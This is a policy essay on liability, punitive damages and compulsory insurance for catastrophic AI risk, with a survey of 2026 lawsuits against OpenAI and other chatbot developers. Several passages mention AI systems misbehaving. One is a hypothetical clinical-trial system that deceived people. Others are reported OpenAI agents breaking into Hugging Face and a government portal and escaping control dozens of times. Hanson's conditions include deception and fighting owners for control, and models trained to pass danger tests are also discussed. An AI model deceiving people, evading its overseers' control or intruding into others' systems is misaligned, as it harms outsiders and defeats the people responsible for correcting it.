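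However, Weil limits how the jury can use the accident. *N* is what a reasonable person would have estimated when the company deployed the system, from the information the company had or should have had. Experts may use the accident to decide which dangers to test for, but they may not treat it as a reason to raise a probability. In the AXRP interview he is less strict and says juries can take the failure into account as long as they don't overdo it.

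The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that one system in ten has a hidden tendency to deceive, which gives it a 50% chance of a near miss and a 2% chance of a catastrophe. The other nine are harmless. Before deployment, the company still faces a 5% chance of a near miss and a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe. A near miss reveals that the system was deceptive, so the jury learns that its chance of causing a catastrophe was 2%. The table shows four ways to set the award, with amounts in billions of dollars.

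| Chance of catastrophe the jury uses | Does it divide by the 5% chance of a near miss? | Award | Company's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | No | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2% | No | 20 | 1 |
| 0.2% | Yes | 40 | 2 |
| 2% | Yes | 400 | 20 |

Only the third award is the right size. The second accounts for the harmless systems but not for the deceptive ones that never have a near miss, so it is half as large as it should be. The fourth counts the same evidence twice. A jury that used everything it had learned from the accident could therefore make a larger mistake than a tax office with a rough estimate.

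The jury would still have some advantages over the tax office. It judges only one system, it knows what kind of failure to look for, and the lawsuit can force the company to hand over its records. These advantages should help most when the main problem is finding out what the company knew, but they help less when experts disagree about whether any AI system could cause a catastrophe.

Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, and he argues that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased. This is true only if the developer can pay the largest awards. If the correct award is $40 billion and half of juries award $10 billion while the rest award $70 billion, the average is correct. But a developer with $50 billion would pay an average of only $30 billion.

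Punitive damages give a developer another reason not to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan points out that, under current law, records showing that a developer knew about a risk can expose it to punitive damages. Weil's standard partly addresses this by including what the company should have known. The jury would then have to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run and what those tests would have found.

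### Hanson's checklist

Hanson would avoid asking a jury for the probability of catastrophe. He proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance, and total damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᵏ

*H* is the victims' loss, and the legislature chooses *M* and *F* in advance. The exponent *k* is the number of Hanson's eight conditions that helped to cause the harm. The first seven are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners were negligent in monitoring it.

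If *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3, damages for the clinical trial would be $180 million if two conditions are met and $1.62 billion if four are. The system clearly acted as an agent and deceived people. Jurors could disagree about whether it could do a wide range of tasks and whether the company was negligent in monitoring it, and their findings on those two conditions could change the damages ninefold.

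Weil makes a similar criticism. Hanson wanted the formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but many of the conditions are matters of degree, and Weil sees little reason to give them equal weight. He thinks it is better to base damages on the expected harm, even if the estimate is poor. He would accept a simpler formula in legislation if someone found one that matched the risk well enough.

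One advantage of Hanson's formula is that developers could roughly predict the damages. He also designed it to cost little if he is right that the danger is small, because companies would then rarely have to pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, said he could see it helping if it applied worldwide. A LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability* describes how its writer first thought the proposal amounted to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, but came to prefer it to a pause.

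Neither formula gives much guidance on an accident that shows a danger in a new way. A legislature would have to add conditions to Hanson's list as it learned about them, but a jury applying Weil's formula could consider the new danger at once.

### Obstacles in American law

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The Restatement, as Ramakrishnan quotes it, refers to an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". A company that thought its clinical trial system was safe would probably not meet this standard. Ramakrishnan thinks some developers would, especially those that defended releasing a dangerous model by saying they had no way to make it safer. But a jury would then be punishing the company's conduct, and the award need not match the expected harm.

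Weil wants courts to drop the requirement, because a careful company can also pay too little for a risk. He doubts they will. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt their approach. Weil suspects that many judges see punitive damages mainly as a way to express disapproval.

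The US Constitution also limits the size of an award. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be acceptable. Weil's $2 billion is 200 times the participants' losses, and the $40 billion needed to cover the risk is 4,000 times. An award of nine times the losses would be $90 million. But in 1993 the court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

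A 2007 Supreme Court decision may be a bigger obstacle. It held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and almost everyone harmed in a catastrophe would be outside it. Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Constitution where a judge's ruling would not, because the statute would warn companies in advance. A warning helps meet the requirement of fair notice, but it's less clear that it would let one group of victims collect for a risk to everybody else.

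Requiring fault also helps when the award is too large to pay. A developer with $10 billion that faces a 5% chance of a $40 billion award expects to pay only $0.5 billion, because it can't lose more than it has. If it spends $0.3 billion on a safeguard that halves the risk of catastrophe, the award falls to $20 billion, which would still bankrupt it, so its expected payment stays the same. If the safeguard protected it from punitive damages, that payment would fall to zero, and the developer would buy the safeguard. Ramakrishnan makes this argument for negligence in general, and it suggests that Weil's proposal might work better for the largest risks if courts kept some requirement of fault.

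Legislatures could change the rules on punitive damages, but a recent proposal for strict liability leaves out near misses. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of frontier AI strictly liable only after a catastrophe, with thresholds that include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage. The clinical trial would not meet these thresholds if all the participants survived. The bill therefore adds strict liability for the harms that developers are least able to pay for, and its summary includes no extra charge for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger.

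### When regulation does better

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study a related policy for products controlled jointly by a person and an AI system, such as self-driving vehicles. In their model, the AI system can cause ordinary accidents that harm third parties and may also create an extreme risk for which full liability is impractical. They find that making a company pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society, even if the company does less research as a result, because it discourages the company from giving the AI system too much control.

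In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can lead to the right amount of autonomy and to balanced research that reduces the AI system's general risk. When the research is aimed at the extreme risk, the rule can't do this, and regulation that limits the extreme risk can work better.

For example, a carmaker might expect its vehicles to do $100 million of ordinary harm, which it can pay for, and $200 million of extreme harm, which it can't. If courts make it pay three times the ordinary harm, it expects to pay $300 million, which equals the total expected harm. Research that halves both risks saves the company and society $150 million each. Research that halves only the extreme risk saves society $100 million but saves the company nothing.

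Weil's formula would reward the second kind of research, because *N* would fall and reduce the award. But the jury would have to recognise that the extreme risk had fallen even though ordinary accidents were as common as before. Regulators would have a similar problem measuring the improvement, but they could still require a particular safeguard, such as an independent check on how the clinical trial system recruits people, without putting a price on the catastrophe it might prevent.

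## Compulsory insurance as a price paid in advance

A legislature can require developers to buy liability insurance before they train or release a model. The developer then pays for the risk in its premium, whether or not anything goes wrong, and the insurer pays the victims if something does. Weil relies on such a rule to have a more cautious insurer assess the danger when a developer dismisses it. The rule also helps when a developer could not pay for the harm on its own.

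Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a model with a 1% chance each year of doing $20 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the start-up can lose only what it owns, so it expects to pay $10 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm but save the start-up only $5 million, so the start-up doesn't buy it.

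If the law requires $20 billion of cover, an insurer that understands the risk must charge at least $200 million a year, but it can charge half as much for a model with the safeguard. The start-up then saves $100 million in premiums by spending $30 million on the safeguard. The premium works like a Pigouvian tax, except that a private company sets it and loses money if it sets it too low. If no insurer will cover the model, the start-up must find $20 billion of capital or keep the model off the market.

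The start-up would not buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, overconfident people also tend to buy too little insurance.

### What the insurer has to know

The example assumes that the insurer knows the risk is 1% and can check the safeguard. A tax office would need the same information. The table shows how much the start-up saves each year, in millions of dollars, by halving the risk, depending on what the insurer can see.

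| Arrangement | Saving if the insurer sees the precaution | Saving if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 5 | 5 |
| Insurance for the whole loss | 100 | 0 |
| Insurance for losses above the first $1 billion | 100 | 5 |

If the start-up is fully insured and the insurer can't see whether it takes the precaution, it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. A deductible, which makes the start-up pay the first part of any loss, restores the incentive it had without insurance but doesn't strengthen it.

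The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff expect insurers to struggle to tell one AI developer's risk from another's, and to base premiums on crude features such as a company's size and sector. Like the flat tax on blasting, such a premium discourages the activity without rewarding care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* largely accepts this, but points out that insurers can also refuse cover to firms that lack particular protections. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use a second form of identification when logging in.

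An insurer has a stronger reason than a tax office to get the estimate right, because it pays for its own mistakes. But a cautious insurer can lose customers to its competitors. If three insurers put the start-up's risk at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the first will offer the lowest premium and win the business. In a new market, insurers may also underprice on purpose to gain customers and collect data on losses.

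### When insurance has made other industries safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research. He argues that insurance can help only where firms would otherwise take too little care, which is most likely when the risk is a rare disaster that would harm outsiders. Whether it helps then depends on how much effort the insurer makes. Insurers try hardest when they cover a few large customers for losses that could ruin the insurer too. They do even better if they specialise in one industry and don't have to worry that competitors will copy their safety advice.

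The evidence from pollution fits this account. Insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm, while insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes increased it. American car insurers, a few of which dominate the market, jointly pay for crash tests that individual drivers could not have organised. In one study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

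Insurers can also reduce what they pay without making anyone safer. Some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who keep damaging findings out of reports after a break-in. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, because insurers then gain less from hiding evidence of carelessness.

His case studies suggest that insurers can price rare disasters they have thought about, but not ones they have overlooked. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid, while insurers that covered businesses for lost trade had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. This record is a reason to doubt that a premium will reflect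 a kind of AI accident nobody has imagined. It is not a reason to prefer a tax office, because governments and investors missed these dangers too.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the main precedent for compulsory insurance against a disaster too large for private insurers. American power companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wanted the government to cover the largest losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and committed the government to covering those losses.

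The act now divides the cost of an accident into layers. Private insurers pay first, and the reactor operators then pay collectively, whichever of them had the accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the first layer at about $500 million and the second at about $13 billion. The industry's liability stops there, leaving the government to deal with the rest. The two private layers would cover less than 1.5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

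The insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and charges more for those that do badly. Its ratings broadly agree with the safety regulator's reports. The operators also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover other losses. Members of the mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs its own inspections. When one company ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

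Insurers may have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government estimate was one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents produced an estimate closer to the insurers'. This is good evidence that insurers can price a disaster with little data, but they usually charge extra when they are uncertain, so some of their apparent foresight may have been caution.

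It is harder to say how much safer the insurers made the plants, because a federal regulator was also inspecting the plants. Confidence has also not led insurers to offer much more cover. After inflation, the maximum American Nuclear Insurers will pay has not grown substantially since 1957.

### Whether to cap what AI developers owe

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also by Trout, would copy much of this system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, nobody else could be sued for them, and the law would cap the amount. The cap would keep premiums affordable, and having only one possible defendant would mean insurers didn't have to cover several companies for the same accident. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful, because at that level they would already be doing what they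 could to make their systems safe.

He offers no measurements for this, and it may not hold. The system described earlier has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion safeguard would halve that risk. A $200 billion cap lowers the expected payment from $10 billion to $2 billion, even if an insurer can pay every dollar. The safeguard would then save $1 billion in premiums instead of $5 billion, so the developer would not buy it.

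A cap also conflicts with Weil's approach, which aims to charge developers for harm above any amount an insurer could pay. A cap that also applied to punitive damages would reduce the largest near-miss awards. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, alongside strict liability and broader punitive damages. It suggests that insurers might cover near-miss awards too.

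Compulsory insurance would turn Weil's award into a price paid in advance. In the clinical trial example, a 5% chance of a $40 billion award would make the basic premium $2 billion. Finding an insurer would be difficult. Trout estimates that even companies with several very large policies have no more than $20 billion of cover in total.

### What insurers offer in 2026

The cover now on sale for AI is far smaller than that. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to accidents caused by AI agents was "silent" cover, meaning it came from older policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have not charged for this risk, and many don't know how much of it they have taken on.

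Many insurers are now trying to exclude AI risk from their coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause excluding generative AI to general liability policies. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms so far.

A few specialist insurers sell AI policies that pay up to $50 million for losses from problems such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright claims. Trout and colleagues, who include insurers, brokers and staff of AI companies, think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if the industry shares its data and agrees on safety standards. This forecast comes from people who hope to sell or use the cover, and it concerns businesses that deploy AI agents more than the developers of the underlying models.

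Developers' existing policies probably cover most ordinary accidents. But those policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a developer whose AI system brought down a power grid would be largely uninsured for the damage. The largest companies can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent, but then no outsider assesses the risk and little outside money is available to pay claims.

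### Many claims at once

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) tests AI risks against six criteria adapted from older insurance theory. For example, losses should happen by chance, and both insurer and customer should find the premium acceptable. The size of the worst possible loss also matters, and with AI it depends on how many customers use the same model. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

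Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $50 million each, and each customer has a 1% chance of losing the full amount in a year. The insurer expects to pay $500 million. European rules require it to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the losses are independent, it needs enough to pay about 19 claims, or just under $1 billion. If every customer relies on one model and a defect would cause all of them to lose the full amount at once, the expected payment is still $500 million, but the insurer needs $50 billion.

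Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. This protects the insurer but leaves the customer to seek compensation from the developer, which makes the developer's own cover more important.

The shortage of data is also worse than in most new markets, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. Last year's accidents are therefore of little use in predicting the risk of next year's systems. Trout and colleagues would base premiums partly on tests of the customer's own AI system, repeated as the system changes. That could work well for an agent that handles refunds. For catastrophes, it has the same problem as a tax on measured danger, since a developer can train a model to do well on the test.

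### A narrow requirement for a few developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that compulsory insurance for frontier AI could do a great deal of good, but only if lawmakers design it carefully. A rule that made thousands of companies buy $100 million of general AI cover would change little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own. Trout would instead require a handful of developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and ban both captives and the usual exclusions.

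Insurers told him that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, but he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to force insurers into a pool if no mutual was formed. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone. But its money would come from companies exposed to the same shock, so an accident bad enough to bankrupt one developer could also frighten investors away from the others just as they had to pay.

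Even then, $2 billion of cover would add little to what a developer worth $50 billion could pay after a $1 trillion disaster. Trout agrees that insurance would do little about the largest developers' inability to pay. He thinks that inability matters less than racing, overconfidence and neglected safety research, but he reaches that view by considering a $20 billion loss rather than a $1 trillion one. He bases his case for compulsory insurance on what a specialist insurer's inspections and research would achieve, and the best evidence for that case comes from nuclear power.

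### The state as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against harm that no private insurer can cover. Developers would pay for this through a fee on each training run of a model above a certain size. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages, partly because he doubts that developers could learn what to fix from a rare and unpredictable award. They might find it safer to spend the money on lawyers than on fixes.

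Governments that promise to cover losses have seldom charged for it according to risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear plant's fee for this cover was its maximum power multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. The federal terrorism insurance programme charges a more or less flat rate, and only after an attack.

To set a better fee, an agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely it is. The agency would pay respondents whose answers are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% say that a certain risk is above 1%, but on average respondents expected only 25% to say so, those who gave that answer earn a reward. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so each respondent expects to earn the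 most by answering honestly, provided most of the others are honest too. A developer would still want a low fee, so the agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

Honest answers can still be wrong, and no payment scheme can make up for the lack of a record of past catastrophes. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods. Like other taxes on computing, the fee would not be lower for developers with better safeguards unless survey respondents were also asked about each developer separately.

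The government would spend the fees on safety research, adding more to a project when a larger number of developers contributed to it. In the earlier example, five developers would each save $50 million from an $80 million project that none would pay for alone. Under Trout's formula, the project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If each developer gave $3.2 million, for a total of $16 million, the government would add $64 million and the project could go ahead. If one developer gave the whole $16 million, the government would add nothing.

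A government can borrow and tax to pay for disasters that would bankrupt any insurer, but it could not pay for human extinction. Trout acknowledges that the fee for that risk is simply a Pigouvian tax.

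## What the law makes AI developers pay today

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by any state over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General argues that people who rely on computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Economists make the same complaint about externalities, but the payments California asks for depend little on how much harm or risk an experiment creates.

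### California's case against OpenAI

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is for public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Courts in negligence cases rarely ask whether an activity was worth its danger to other people, so the nuisance claim could cover decisions that negligence law usually doesn't.

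OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that the company also denies obstructing the state's investigation and has found no other incident as severe. California points to an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. California also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were attacks on outsiders. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

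The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe $400,000. But in a 1973 case about encyclopaedia sales, California's highest court counted one violation for each person misled. If ten million people had heard OpenAI's assurances about its testing, counting each of them as a violation would bring the total to $50 billion. The total therefore depends mostly on how a judge counts violations. The judge can charge less than $2,500 for a minor violation but not more for a grave one, so the maximum penalty per violation is the same whether an agent shut down a hospital or copied some test answers.

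California also asks for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profit from its misconduct. The amount depends on the company's gain, not on other people's loss. Suppose a developer can save $5 million by leaving either of two tests unmonitored. Monitoring would prevent $1 million of expected harm in the first test and $100 million in the second. Disgorgement takes the same $5 million in both cases. If the state discovers only half of unmonitored tests, the developer still expects to gain $2.5 million from leaving either one unmonitored. A developer that expected to pay for the harm would monitor only the second test, which is also best for society.

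None of this money would pay for Hugging Face's repairs. California also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, but the money Hugging Face spent on forensic specialists and new machines did not go to OpenAI. Hugging Face would have to bring its own suit to recover it.

The case's other results may matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. Such an order would work like regulation of a single company. Ho also thinks discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Insurers and later courts could use that account to judge the risk, but the public may never see it if the parties settle before trial.

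### The other state lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, mostly over what ChatGPT tells its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer law, plus damages for negligence and for defects in ChatGPT. The damages would rise with the harm, so Florida's suit comes closer than California's to the charge that Weil and Shavell have in mind. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

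Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe, especially for children. Iowa adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. The states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (Report.az, 2026). Such an order would be closer to a ban than a price, because nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a model shares human values.

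### Suits by users and their families

Most people who have sued chatbot developers over injuries are users or their relatives, so they are closer to customers than to third parties. Their cases still matter to third parties, who will face many of the same legal questions if they sue.

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let all but one of her claims go ahead. The defendants had argued that the US Constitution protected users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Dinçer (2025), in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, explains that the judge rejected this argument because the right depends on a speaker who intends to say something, and a chatbot's calculations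 do not amount to that intention. Dinçer works for an organisation that helped bring the case.

The companies settled with Garcia in January 2026 and did not disclose the amount. The settlement ended the case before a jury could hear it or a higher court could review the ruling. It also gave other developers little idea what a similar death would cost them.

The parents of a 16-year-old boy filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025. Their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Metz reports in Bloomberg that the family's lawyer objected to OpenAI's argument that the boy had violated its terms and conditions. That defence would be little use against a third party, who never agreed to any terms.

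A California court began coordinating such cases in February 2026 so that one judge could manage them. There were 12 at the start, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that lawyers expected at least 50 cases and years of litigation.

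### Suits by strangers

A few cases do concern third parties. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had built up his delusions that people were plotting against him. His estate is also suing, in federal court, and in April 2026 the judge there refused to pause its case while hers continued (Daily Journal, 2026). Both estates rely on the same kinds of claim, including negligence and strict liability, so the two cases may show whether courts protect third parties as well as they protect users.

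The largest group of third-party suits follows the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. By September, victims and their families had filed 37. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account for discussions of gun violence eight months before the shooting. The company closed the account, and the shooter opened another. The victims allege that OpenAI's safety team wanted to tell the police and that its public relations officials overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision.

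OpenAI wants the American court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia would be a better place to hear them. The choice of court could change the damages for the same injury. Canada's highest court capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978. Inflation has since raised the cap to more than C$450,000, but American juries have awarded many times that.

A victim of a user's crime must also show that the developer had a duty to prevent it. American law usually imposes no duty to protect a stranger from a third person, although California has required psychotherapists to do so since a 1976 case in which a patient killed a woman he had threatened. OpenAI relies on the usual rule in suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT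 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument looks weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had reviewed the conversations. If courts accept it in both cases, a developer would owe strangers nothing for failing to report a dangerous user, even when reporting would have taken little effort.

### Whether an AI model is a product

Product liability lets people sue a manufacturer for injuries caused by a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Most American states let injured bystanders sue this way too. But the law developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service.

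The judge in *Garcia* accepted that Character.AI was a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. That distinction could matter in the Florida State University cases, where OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product at all (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs have since amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the new versions.

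Even if OpenAI loses this argument, its victims will not get the strict liability that applies to blasting. A blasting firm pays for the harm it causes even if its dynamite works perfectly, but a product's maker pays only if the product is defective. Florida's complaint offers several ways to show a defect: ChatGPT might be less safe than ordinary users expect, its dangers might outweigh its benefits, or a reasonable alternative design might have avoided the harm.

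These tests can leave developers not paying for a lot of harm. Suppose a chatbot brings its users $200 million of benefits a year and does $20 million of harm to outsiders, and no reasonable redesign would reduce the harm. A court that weighs dangers against benefits would find no defect, so the outsiders would bear the $20 million. Liability for design defects therefore has much the same gap as negligence, despite its reputation as strict liability.

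### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Under strict liability, the rule Weil prefers, victims need not prove a defect or carelessness. The rule already applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and Porcaro thinks advanced AI is one. Developers describe their models' safeguards as imperfect, so some danger to other people's computers remains however careful developers are. Like Weil, Porcaro adds that strict liability would spare courts from defining reasonable care and encourage better safeguards.

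The rule requires the danger to remain even when everyone takes reasonable care. On this point, each side in the California case has made an argument that helps the other. OpenAI replied that every major lab has the same problem, which suggests that ordinary care is not enough and so supports strict liability. California claims that OpenAI ignored warning signs and lacked proper oversight, which suggests that reasonable care would have prevented the attack, in which case negligence law can deal with it.

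Another difficulty is that the rule has traditionally covered activities that threaten people's bodies and property. Porcaro concedes that financial loss and stolen data fit it poorly, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not qualify. An attack that cut off a hospital's power and injured patients might.

The condition that the activity not be "one of common usage" may be the hardest to meet. It isn't met just because only a few companies build frontier models. Under the Restatement's commentary, electricity lines and gas mains are in common usage even if one company runs them all, because they reach most people's homes. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in that state alone, so a court could easily treat it the same way.

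A victim would do better to define the activity more narrowly, for example as testing unreleased models for hacking ability with the usual safeguards removed. Few companies do this, and the public has no connection to it. The narrow definition fits the July tests well, but it could encourage developers to test less and release sooner if they were strictly liable for accidents during testing and liable only for negligence after release. A legislature could avoid this by applying the same rule to both stages, and Porcaro sees state legislatures as an alternative to waiting for the courts.

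### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software is a product, and covers AI systems, cloud services and other software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that the company was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the directive also extends liability to medically recognised psychological harm and removes the old caps.

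The directive makes some cases easier to prove. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A company also can't reduce what it owes by blaming a hacker who exploited a weakness in its software. This could help the victims of a hijacked AI agent, if they can show that the weakness was a defect.

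But only individuals can claim, and not for property or data that they use solely for work. If a defective agent destroyed a family's photographs and a shop's sales records, the family could recover its loss under the directive but the shop could not. Hugging Face could not claim either, because it is a company. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. Companies generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could protect a developer whose model fails in a previously unknown way.

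Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). EU directives do not normally bind private companies directly, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law for a while.

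The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier for injured individuals and businesses to prove that an AI system's operator or developer was at fault. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Ganado Advocates, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026), leaving such claims to national law. Britain's Law Commission is still consulting, until January 2027, on whether to treat software and AI as products, and expects to report late that year.

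### American bills and shields

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under US federal law. Victims could sue developers for defects, careless design and inadequate warnings. Companies that deploy an AI system would be liable if they substantially changed or deliberately misused it. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

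The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures and has no legal force until a state passes it. Under the bill, every company in the supply chain that contributed to the harm could be liable for the victim's whole loss, and a developer could not use a contract to pass its share to its customers. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The bill sets no cap on damages.

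The bill would also make it harder for the developer of an open-weight model to avoid liability by blaming a stranger who removed the safeguards. The developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change and that the change caused the harm. Since users often remove safeguards, few developers could say they had not expected it. This could make publishing a powerful model very expensive. Whether that is the bill's main advantage or its main drawback depends on how much good the published model does.

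However, the bill still requires a defect and directs courts to consider whether the developer's testing, monitoring and security were reasonable. A developer that did these things well could still avoid paying. The institute's other model bill imposes strict liability for catastrophes, so it would close this gap only for harm above its thresholds.

Other proposals would reduce what developers pay. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their AI systems make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them, as long as the developers publish certain technical information. A patient harmed by a bad recommendation would have to sue the doctor instead of the developer. Doctors who expected to be sued would pay less for an unreliable system, so its developer would still bear some of the cost, but only if doctors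 could tell which systems were unreliable. The bill will lapse on the same date as the AI LEAD Act unless Congress passes it.

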